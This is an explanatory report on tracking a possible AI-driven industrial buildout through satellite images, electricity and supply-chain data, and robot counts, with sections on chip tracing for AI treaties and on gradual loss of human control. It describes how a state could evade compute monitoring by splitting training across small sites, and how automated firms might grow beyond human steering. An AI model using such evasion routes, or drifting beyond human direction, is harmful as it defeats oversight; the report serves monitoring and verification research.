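# Tracking the growth of automated industry: what satellites, electricity data and supply chains can show

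## What a fast automated buildout would be, and what there is to measure

Industrial capacity is the most that a set of plants and machines can produce in a given time. In a rich country it grows slowly, and physical output takes decades to double. Some researchers argue that this doubling time might fall to about a year if AI systems and robots could do the work that people now do in factories, on building sites and in mines. They call this an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth in physical production once machines can build the machines that production needs and replace its workers. No economy grows that fast today. If one did, the signs an observer could measure would depend on how the growth worked.

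### From robots to factories to more robots

Labour limits ordinary investment because a firm that builds a second factory has to find people to run it. If robots could build and run factories, those factories could make parts, machine tools and more robots. The new robots could then build more factories, along with the power plants and mines that supply them. Each round would begin with more workers than the last, so growth would compound instead of stopping when labour ran out.

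Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes the process in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human labourers, for instance by following their work through phone cameras and advising them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers, better-run firms and a shift of office staff into manual jobs would together raise physical output about tenfold. That gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work too, until machines can do every job in the economy, including making more machines. A whole set of factories would reproduce itself, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The final stage is nanotechnology, with very small machines that build a very wide range of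 structures. For this stage, the note puts the fastest doubling time at days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. This is highly speculative, and measurement is already hard without it.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that robot factories could reproduce themselves in about a year. The first starts from American manufacturing, which yields about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital. At that rate capital could reproduce itself in roughly two years, and skilful AI management might shorten that by a factor of two to four. The second assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it earns back its price in five months. The expense of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. They say these estimates are rough, and one of their appendices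 gives a final figure of "a few years".

### What the input-output tables imply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used far more detailed data, from input-output tables that list what every industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers, which takes so long that the latest detailed set, covering 402 industries, describes 2017. Companion tables give the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

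The technical version of the calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, treats it as a balance. Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output. Some of it goes to other industries as materials (*Ax*) and some replaces worn-out equipment (*Dx*). If nobody consumes or exports anything, all the rest becomes new capital. Let *K* give the capital that each industry needs per unit of yearly output. An economy in which every industry grows at the same rate *g* then satisfies

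*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

The highest *g* that solves this with every output positive is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. The matching *x* is the mix of industries needed to sustain it, which is heavy on machinery, metals and construction. In an economy with only one industry, if a dollar's worth of machines produces 60 cents' worth of new machines a year, after subtracting the cost of materials and wear, the stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

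Today's economy falls far short of this maximum because labour is limited. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital, since extra factories would have no one to staff them. Robots would remove that limit. Binder assumes that AI can do whatever human workers do at a competitive cost, and that no other technology improves. *Part 1* then adds the cost of robots and computing, poorer ores and construction delays, and arrives at a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run at emergency levels, or nine months if they never stop. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one.

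The buildout would take time because the present economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machines that make machines. In Binder's model of the transition, which *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* describes in full, the output of electricity and other utilities takes 4.3 years to double at present working hours, then only about two years to double again. If all plants ran round the clock, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would raise that to about four. Utilities grow slowly because they are already large and need a great deal of equipment to expand. Machinery and primary metals start small and double within months, so they should show signs of a buildout before electricity does.

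The agreement on "about a year" is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of a factory's output with its capital. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* also argued that chip production, with its complex supply chain and long lead times, could hold everything back. The reply was that chips make up a small share of the capital required, but that nobody had yet checked this in detail. Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder answers that if people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. This assumes that workers displaced from other tasks can do the remaining one. The one-year figure's largest assumption is full automation. *Part 1* accepts that the economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but argues that their forecast then amounts to saying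 that full automation will not arrive.

### How many robots the world makes now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the world's robot production in 2025 and the trend leading up to it.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
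| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière warn against trusting the striking trend for humanoid robots. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines cannot yet do much useful work. Quadrupeds are a better guide because firms buy them for inspection and security. The trends also don't include the feedback loop, since human engineers and workers still run the factories. Production can speed up without that loop. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War demand shock and 2.8-fold a year after it.

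The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives a second count for robot arms. It puts installations of industrial robots in 2025 at more than 600,000, up 11 per cent, and the number in use at 5 million, up 9 per cent. A stock growing at 9 per cent doubles in about eight years. The two sources roughly agree on the level and the pace, as one would hope for a product that factories have bought in quantity since the 1990s.

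The yardstick here is a buildout that makes one million humanoid robots a year. That is about 60 times the 2025 figure, or six doublings, and twice what present supplies of precision gears could support. Still, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. A buildout of this size therefore does not require an industrial explosion, though it could be an early step towards one.

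### What an observer can count

A buildout on this scale would leave four kinds of traces: sites, energy use, movements of goods and finished machines. The sites would be factories, power plants, mines and data centres, and the goods moving between them would include motors, gears, chips and steel.

Each of these traces shows something different. A new site is visible before it produces anything, but its exterior shows little about what happens inside or for how many hours a day. Energy use follows activity more closely, but it doesn't show whether a factory is making robots or refrigerators. Shipments of parts can be quite specific to a product, unless the firm makes its own parts on site. People most want to know the number of finished robots, but these appear only after the other traces.

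Humanoid robots are also hard to count, even though their makers are eager to advertise them. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 include at least four different figures. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while its competitor Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). Another Chinese industry report puts China's shipments at more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

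Definitions may account for part of the gap. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) describes a dispute between the two largest makers, Agibot and Unitree, over whether a machine with a human torso on wheels counts as a humanoid. Unitree says it doesn't. But the two research firms also differ on Unitree's own shipments, with 5,900 in one count and more than 7,000 in the other, so the disagreement over wheeled machines probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

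Sources disagree less about how fast robot shipments are growing than about how many robots are shipped. Smart Analytics Global puts shipments at 5,100 one year and 19,100 the next, a factor of 3.7, and Counterpoint reports growth of nearly 300 per cent, a factor of almost four. Both imply a doubling time of about six months. A count that always misses the same share of machines still gives the right growth rate, but it will understate it if growth shifts to machines the count doesn't cover. Shipment figures cover robots that leave the factory for a customer. Robots that a manufacturer kept to build its next factory might not appear in those figures, and Davidson and Hadshar expect early autonomous robots to specialise in that kind of work.

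Official-looking totals are also published late. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation published its figures for 2025 on 24 September 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. This delay is one part of the detection lag, the time between a change on the ground and when someone able to act learns of it. A sector doubling every year would grow by about two-thirds in those nine months.

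### Capacity, checking and error

A factory's capacity can differ greatly from its output. By Denain and Rivière's figures, RoboFab, the humanoid robot factory of the American firm Agility Robotics, makes between 150 and 500 robots a year against a stated target of 10,000. Treating the target as output would overstate production at least twentyfold. Counting only new buildings can also understate growth, because many plants stand idle at night or on weekends and could produce more by running longer hours. In Binder's transition model, longer hours alone shorten the first doubling of utilities by almost two years, before accounting for construction delays.

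Monitoring means collecting information on what firms and governments build and produce, with or without the owner's cooperation. All the robot counts above are monitoring. Verification is the narrower task of checking a specific declaration or commitment against independent evidence. A declaration is an owner's or government's formal statement of what plants, machines or stocks it has. If a government declared ten robot factories with a joint capacity of one million humanoids a year, inspectors could verify this by visiting the ten and testing that figure. They could confirm the whole declaration without learning of an eleventh factory. Finding it would take monitoring, even if its owner had not hidden it. The main difficulty with a fast buildout may be undercounting, with plants going up in full view faster than anyone counts them.

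Any search for such plants will miss some and wrongly pick out other sites. Suppose a country has 1,000 large new industrial sites, of which 20 make robots. A method that finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly picks 5 per cent of the other 980 has two missed cases and 49 false alarms. It catches 90 per cent of the robot plants, but only about one in four of the 67 sites on its list makes robots. Applying a second method with the same error rates to those 67 sites would cut the list to about 19, of which 16 make robots, but would raise the number of missed plants from two to four. This holds only if the two methods err independently, and both may miss a robot plant that looks like a warehouse and draws power like one.

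Even perfect figures for production and employment would not show who directs the growth. Growth is under human direction when identifiable people decide what is built and can stop it. In the first stage that Forethought describes, human labourers still do the physical work while AI systems come to direct production. A factory at this stage could look much like any other from the road, with a full car park and a shift changing at the gate.

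## Four views on whether people could keep track of it

Few people have asked whether outsiders could track this kind of growth. Forethought's researchers say the industrial explosion has had "remarkably little attention", and most of the relevant material comes from related debates about data centres, AI treaties, human control and the spread of new technology.

Those debates produced four views. One is that large physical growth is visible from outside, so satellites and public records can track it. Another is that governments should trace scarce parts from the plants that make them and require owners to declare what they hold, because searching for sites is a weaker method. Some writers argue that people could see all of the growth and still lose the power to direct it. Others expect machines to spread through the physical economy slowly enough for ordinary statistics and regulators to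 keep up.

The views about satellites and scarce parts come from work on data centres and AI chips. Applying them to robot factories is an inference, which is stronger on some points than on others.

### Large sites show from outside

Epoch AI argues that big data centres are hard to hide, in part because of the heat they produce. A standard Nvidia rack of AI chips is a little over two metres tall, covers about half a square metre of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses about 10. Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid carries it to large chillers or cooling towers, which have to stand outdoors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project is poor because a project of this size is much harder to keep secret. The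 size of the workforce also makes secrecy harder. In July 2025, about 3,000 people were working on the site of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database built on this idea. The database uses satellite images and building permits to check capacity and progress independently, whereas an earlier Epoch database relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports. It began with 13 American sites holding the equivalent of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 15 per cent of the computing capacity delivered worldwide by chip makers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The work has also spread beyond the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data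 centre.

Epoch can estimate how much its site list misses only because it separately estimates how many AI chips companies have sold. Someone compiling a list of robot factories would need a similar total to compare it with, but the counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group with long experience of studying nuclear sites from above, is more concerned with exaggeration than with secrecy. Its 2026 report, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compares companies' announcements with dated images. In April 2025 Khazna, the firm building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete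 in August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the firm had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and the images rule that out.

The report's other case is Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra ones after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12, within xAI's new limit of 15.

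In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look generic. Epoch AI's searches usually begin with text. It first heard of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, then searched images of the county for cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. Relying on text is a small handicap if growth is open and somebody writes about each project, but a bigger one if there are many modest sites. Epoch warns that data centres below 100 megawatts, which are less likely to make the news, could add up to a significant share of computing.

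Images would show land clearing, foundations and roofs at a robot factory just as they do at a data centre, so checking a company's stated progress should work about as well. Recognising a robot factory would be much harder. Epoch looks for outdoor cooling, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from warehouses and factories, so the same test would screen out robot factories.

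### Tracing scarce inputs instead

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement if either might use the full resources of a state to cheat. They propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on detecting secret data centres.

One reason is that a cheat could split up the computing. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 H100 chips. A single data centre holding them all would probably be detectable. But methods for training one AI system across distant sites are improving, and a state could divide the chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 per cent, Scher and Thiergart think a determined government could easily afford it. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American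 homes use, and around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a fixed amount of computing becomes harder to spot from its power use.

They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would restrict. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. If a rule covered every medium-sized data centre, inspectors would still be looking for AI chips, so they would visit many irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks.

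Their remaining argument is that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, in fewer than 20 plants, and watching those plants is easier than watching every building where the chips might end up. Inspectors would first locate the chips, at the plants or through declarations and visits, and then use cameras or secure hardware to make sure they stayed where their owners said. The *Summary*, a shorter account that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2026, still recommends tracking chips first.

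*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that owners used their declared computing as claimed. The second is to detect undeclared computing, which requires accounting for all use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three rely on hardware, namely security features inside the chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to them. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which satellite images only supplement. People will probably be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, so the methods that depend on people are closer to ready.

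Lennart Heim, one of the co-authors, had already argued in 2024, together with Konstantin Pilz, that images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that images can't show the chips, but defends using images to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. These positions are compatible. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two camps comes from different assumptions about cheating, and Scher and Thiergart themselves say that watching data centres may be enough when the situation is not very adversarial. They would like governments to monitor both.

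A buildout that nobody hides is closer to that milder case, so satellites should be more useful for tracking it. But production scattered across many sites is hard to track even when it's done openly. Agility Robotics is aiming for a plant that makes 10,000 robots a year. A hundred plants that size would make a million humanoids a year, and none of them would look remarkable.

The other two arguments for tracing chips are weaker when applied to robots. Binder points out that a humanoid uses parts similar to a car's, such as motors, batteries and sensors, so it is much harder to tell what a shipment of motors is for than a shipment of AI chips. The industry is also spread across more companies. China alone has more than 500 key enterprises in humanoid robotics, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). Precision gears may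 be the best candidate for tracing, because current supply would support only about half a million humanoids a year.

Fast growth could also add producers to a supply chain that now has only a few. Scher and Thiergart worry that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips, bypassing the monitored plants. They expect many current verification methods to fail against very capable AI and think trying to design replacements now is probably futile. A robot maker with enough machine tools could start making its own gears without inventing a new method.

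### Schemes aimed at robots themselves

No one appears to have published a version of these chip proposals for robots, in which owners would declare how many robots their plants can make and outsiders would check the figure. The closest thing is China's identity code for humanoids, which the government introduced in May 2026. Each robot gets a 29-digit number identifying its country, maker, model and serial number, and makers may not sell or deploy a humanoid in China without one. Xinhua reported that more than 100 companies had joined and issued codes to over 28,000 machines.

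That is well above the 16,000 or so humanoids that Denain and Rivière think the world made in 2025, although the 28,000 may include older machines. If "deployed" includes robots that a company keeps for its own factory, a register like this could be more useful than a count of shipments, which would miss them. The register would still omit robotic arms, driverless excavators and other machines that aren't humanoids, and it wouldn't measure the capacity to make robots.

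The Chinese authorities want to use the ID codes to trace defects, assign liability and help exporters, and never meant them to measure capacity. Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026) also reports a claim by Yu Xiuming, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, that the codes will keep robots under control across industries and jobs. The codes might help the authorities trace a dangerous robot to its maker, but they would not show who had decided to build the next 10,000 robots.

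The United States has asked broader questions in a federal trade investigation, which sought information on current and projected demand for robots, industrial machinery and their parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, submitted comments. Answers to the investigation's questions could provide a useful baseline, but they would not amount to a system for tracking growth.

### Growth in plain view and out of human hands

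In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and grow beyond people's ability to steer them. Even a complete register of robots and factories would not show the loss of control that worries him. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and that the pressure to serve them would weaken as AI took over that work.

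Both accounts could come true without a secret factory or a sudden seizure of power. A firm might let AI choose its suppliers because its competitors do, and then let AI plan its next plant for the same reason. It could file accurate financial reports, obtain every permit and please its shareholders. An observer with perfect production figures would see a successful company, but people might no longer be able to make it, and all the others like it, change course.

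Binder applies similar reasoning to states. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers who get their money from oil can often ignore their people already, and full automation could put every government in that position. He doesn't think this is inevitable. The same machines could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation, and he expects the main obstacles to be political.

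Outsiders already struggle to see who is behind some ordinary data centres. Even after Epoch works out a site's capacity, it sometimes cannot tell who uses the site, or how much of it they use, because cloud companies keep their rental deals secret. This is weak evidence for the larger fear, since the companies know who their customers are. But it does show that measuring a building is not always enough to identify the people in charge of it.

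The argument is hard to test. A manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it leaves much the same paperwork as one who thinks each one through. Kulveit and his co-authors recognise the problem and call for ways to measure human influence. Without good measures, observers could mistake ordinary automation for a loss of control, or the reverse.

### Slow enough for ordinary statistics

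Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They argue that laboratories can invent new AI methods very quickly, while turning those methods into useful products, getting organisations to adopt them and reorganising work around them can remain slow.

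Factories are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains took decades, because owners first had to redesign the plant's layout around electric power and change how people worked. Safety also slows adoption. A robot that moves heavy loads near people has to be reliable in real conditions, and developers of self-driving cars have found that reaching that reliability takes years of cautious use on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in charge, with more and more of their work being to instruct and supervise AI systems.

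Their essay is about AI in general and does not discuss how to count factories. But if they are right about the pace, existing statistics would probably be good enough. With the stock of industrial robots growing by 9 per cent a year, a total published nine months late is only about 7 per cent too low, and the stock grows by about half between American business censuses, which are held every five years. If the stock doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold between censuses.

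Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. He argues that a few extra years make little difference to the overall picture, because nobody knows whether AI that can do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer. But that evidence is mostly about software, where he says the comparison works best, and it doesn't show how long a steelworks would take to reorganise. A delay of a few years could also be very valuable to a government that has no monitoring system yet.

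The two sides are closer than they seem on what would follow from full automation. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect very rapid change, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They also agree that governments need more capacity to track the AI industry. Binder's growth rates assume full automation, so the dispute is largely about when AI capable of it will exist and how quickly firms could put it to work.

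### What the disagreements turn on

Evidence could help with most of the questions that divide these writers:

- **What do images measure?** They can follow construction at a known site. It is less clear that they could distinguish a robot factory from one that makes washing machines, or a plant running one shift from a plant running three.
- **What do power data add?** Scher and Thiergart think a 6-megawatt site is too small to find by its electricity use. Power data may be more helpful for judging how busy a known factory is, if someone can obtain them.
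- **Can anyone trace the inputs?** This depends on whether some part of a robot is nearly as scarce and specific as an AI chip, and on whether it remains so once demand soars.
- **Would owners and governments grant access?** Counting chips in a data centre means letting inspectors in. Binder argues that an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, so an agreement between the largest powers might leave out the country where growth was fastest.
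- **Would the information come in time?** The builders of the data centres in Epoch's first list needed, or expected to need, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Anyone who notices the land clearing has some warning. A factory that adds a night shift gives almost none.
- **Can anyone observe control?** Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, while Kulveit and his co-authors expect human influence to drain away. In either case a visitor might find people at their desks approving what the machines propose, and would need some way to find out what happens when one of them refuses.

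## What satellite images can and cannot measure

Data centres are the best-tested case for satellite monitoring, because Epoch AI has published its method, including the formulas and some of its mistakes. Its researchers start with a report of a building and end with an estimate of its power demand. Some of the steps would work just as well on a robot factory, but the one that converts a count of fans into megawatts relies on heat that a robot factory wouldn't need to remove.

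### From cleared land to megawatts

A search usually starts from text, as it did with Amazon's data centres in Mississippi, but looking for one site can also turn up others. The researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

Once analysts have a location, they date the construction using free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme. Each pixel covers a square about ten metres on a side, so cars are invisible, but cleared land and finished roofs are easy to see. The satellites return often enough to show roughly when each appeared. Anyone can do this part of the work. For example, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a public webinar, compared free images of an Amazon site taken a year apart.

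Identifying equipment requires much sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Companies such as Vantor and Airbus sell them. At that resolution, cooling units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and backup generators look like plain boxes in a row beside the building. American substations usually look like grey slabs covered with boxes and cables, while Chinese ones are often inside buildings, with only the cables visible.

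The researchers then convert the cooling equipment into power. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so the cooling has to be able to remove that heat at full load. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a statistical model that estimates a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas do the rest:

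IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power that the computers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT power. The default peak PUE is 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for all others.

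Images of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates that each tower can remove about 30 megawatts of heat, or 210.5 megawatts for all seven. A permit document lists the towers' total capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's usual conversion is that three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat. That puts the permitted capacity at 211.7 megawatts, less than 1 per cent above the model's estimate.

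The cooling system removes all of the computers' heat and some or all of the heat from the rest of the facility. At a PUE of 1.2, this implies that the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 237 megawatts for the whole site.

### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, where the researchers had only a less direct reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference. But they had tuned the model on the reference data after finding larger errors at first, so this range probably overstates the model's accuracy. A further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.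 Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though the researchers have not seen errors that large in practice.

An error of a factor of 1.4 is usually tolerable for a data centre. It is a bigger problem for something that doubles every year, because it equals six months of growth. Random errors would partly cancel across many sites, but a mistake about one type of equipment would recur wherever that equipment appeared.

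The researchers made an error of this kind at Fairwater, Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin. They mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. The error was easy to catch because that figure is unrealistic for a building of that size, but there would have been little reason to check a wrong figure that was believable.

The model cannot assess buildings without obvious outdoor fans, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

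The best protection against error is to use several estimates that don't share the same weakness. The researchers compared six for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, some based on direct reports of power capacity and others on the cooling or the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Permits also help, though they describe what a company planned to build, while images show what it has installed.

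### Two companies' announcements against the images

In its case studies, the Federation of American Scientists used images for an easier task, checking claims about sites whose locations were already public. One site was the data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose steel frame Khazna announced too early. The images did confirm the company's announcement on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground there. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which a sharper image from a month later shows was the start of a road. Sentinel-2's ten-metre pixels were enough to confirm the groundbreaking, but checking the steel frame required sharper images.

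Khazna's original schedule allowed 15 months for the whole site, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025, Khazna was saying that the first phase would be complete in December 2026. Someone who knew the industry could have doubted the original date without any images, but the images showed how far behind the project was.

The other case study is of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which is best known for the gas turbines that xAI installed without permission. Photographs taken from an aeroplane hired for the purpose revealed the turbines, although the Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images could have revealed them too.

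Its analyst also used images to estimate the capacity of a new substation there. In July 2024 the local utility had published a labelled satellite picture showing a planned 150-megawatt substation. Another substation of about the same size later appeared on the site, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply 150 megawatts. This matches the extra power that the utility said it would provide. The estimate was good, but it depended on the utility having labelled a similar substation nearby. Estimates from the cooling equipment at Colossus were much rougher, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts against a published figure of 300.

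### What stays indoors

Heim and Pilz objected that satellite images reveal little about the chips in a building or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied, in part, that the inside of a building is visible before the roof goes on. Images from that period can show the foundations and possibly how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

Heim and Pilz are largely right about the chips. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers the type from records of which company owned which chips when the site opened. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's estimated power, the only figure that comes from the image, by what one such chip and its share of the supporting equipment would draw.

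The cooling equipment visible in satellite images indicates how much power a site could use, but not how much it is using, because a count of the fans doesn't show how fast they turn. Analysts can sometimes tell whether a building is operating at all. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives examples from Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. In a June 2025 image, some of the fans on Building 1 had coloured streaks, a sign that they were spinning, because satellites commonly record each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 there was water vapour above Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars stood outside, so Epoch AI counted it as operational.

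These observations can show whether a building is operating, but one with a few fans turning could be nearly full or nearly empty. The dates are also rough, because the researchers had only seven high-resolution images of the site. Building 4 could have reached full operation at any time between the March and May images.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are generally better for tracking construction than operation. Tracking construction may be enough for data centres, if their owners are in a hurry to use the expensive chips they have bought. But most of what an observer wants to know about a robot factory concerns its operation.

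### A robot factory from above

A robot assembly hall has far fewer distinctive features visible from above than a data centre. Assembling and testing robots requires power and ventilation, but not large banks of chillers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a large building with only trucks or loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. This rule is sensible for finding data centres, but it would misclassify a robot factory as a warehouse because the factory also receives parts and ships products by truck.

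Parked cars might help distinguish a factory from a warehouse in satellite images for a while. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot factory, so a factory like it should have many cars outside. As robots took over those jobs, the cars would disappear and the factory would look even more like a warehouse.

Suppose, though, that an analyst already knows which buildings make humanoid robots. Their floor area then gives a rough idea of how many they could produce. Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab's target of 10,000 robots a year and assume that the factory will really manage 60 per cent of it. Spread over 70,000 square feet, 6,000 robots a year comes to about 0.09 per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so this seems reasonable. At that density, a million humanoids a year would need

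1,000,000 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 11 million square feet

That is about one square kilometre, or two factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would be easy to see from orbit, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a few big distribution centres.

The trouble is that 0.09 is an estimate of what RoboFab might do, and its actual output is still far lower. The floor area needed for a million robots varies enormously with the figure one uses:

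| Robots a year from a 70,000 sq ft building | Floor area for one million a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (Agility's target) | 7 million sq ft |
| 6,000 (Denain and Rivière's assumption) | about 11 million sq ft |
| 500 (top of the range for current output) | 140 million sq ft |
| 150 (bottom of that range) | 467 million sq ft |

An analyst who measured 11 million square feet of robot factories in satellite images could not tell whether they made 24,000 robots a year or 1.6 million, because the roofs would be identical. Output could rise almost seventyfold over time as the owners installed equipment, fixed their production lines and added shifts, and an optical satellite would record very little of the change.

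Building size is an imprecise guide to the number of robots for several other reasons. A roof shows only a building's footprint, so a four-storey factory has about four times the floor area it appears to have. The figure of 0.09 also leaves out the space suppliers need to make motors and gears. A company that made these parts itself would need a bigger building for the same number of robots.

Retooling may be the biggest problem, because it requires no new building. Denain and Rivière note that Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, converted from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. At 0.09 robots per square foot, a plant that size could make 270,000 humanoids a year, so four could make more than a million. Retooling them would skip land clearing and foundation work, the stages that satellites record best. Extra trucks and discarded machinery might appear outside,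 but they would also appear when a plant switched to a new car model.

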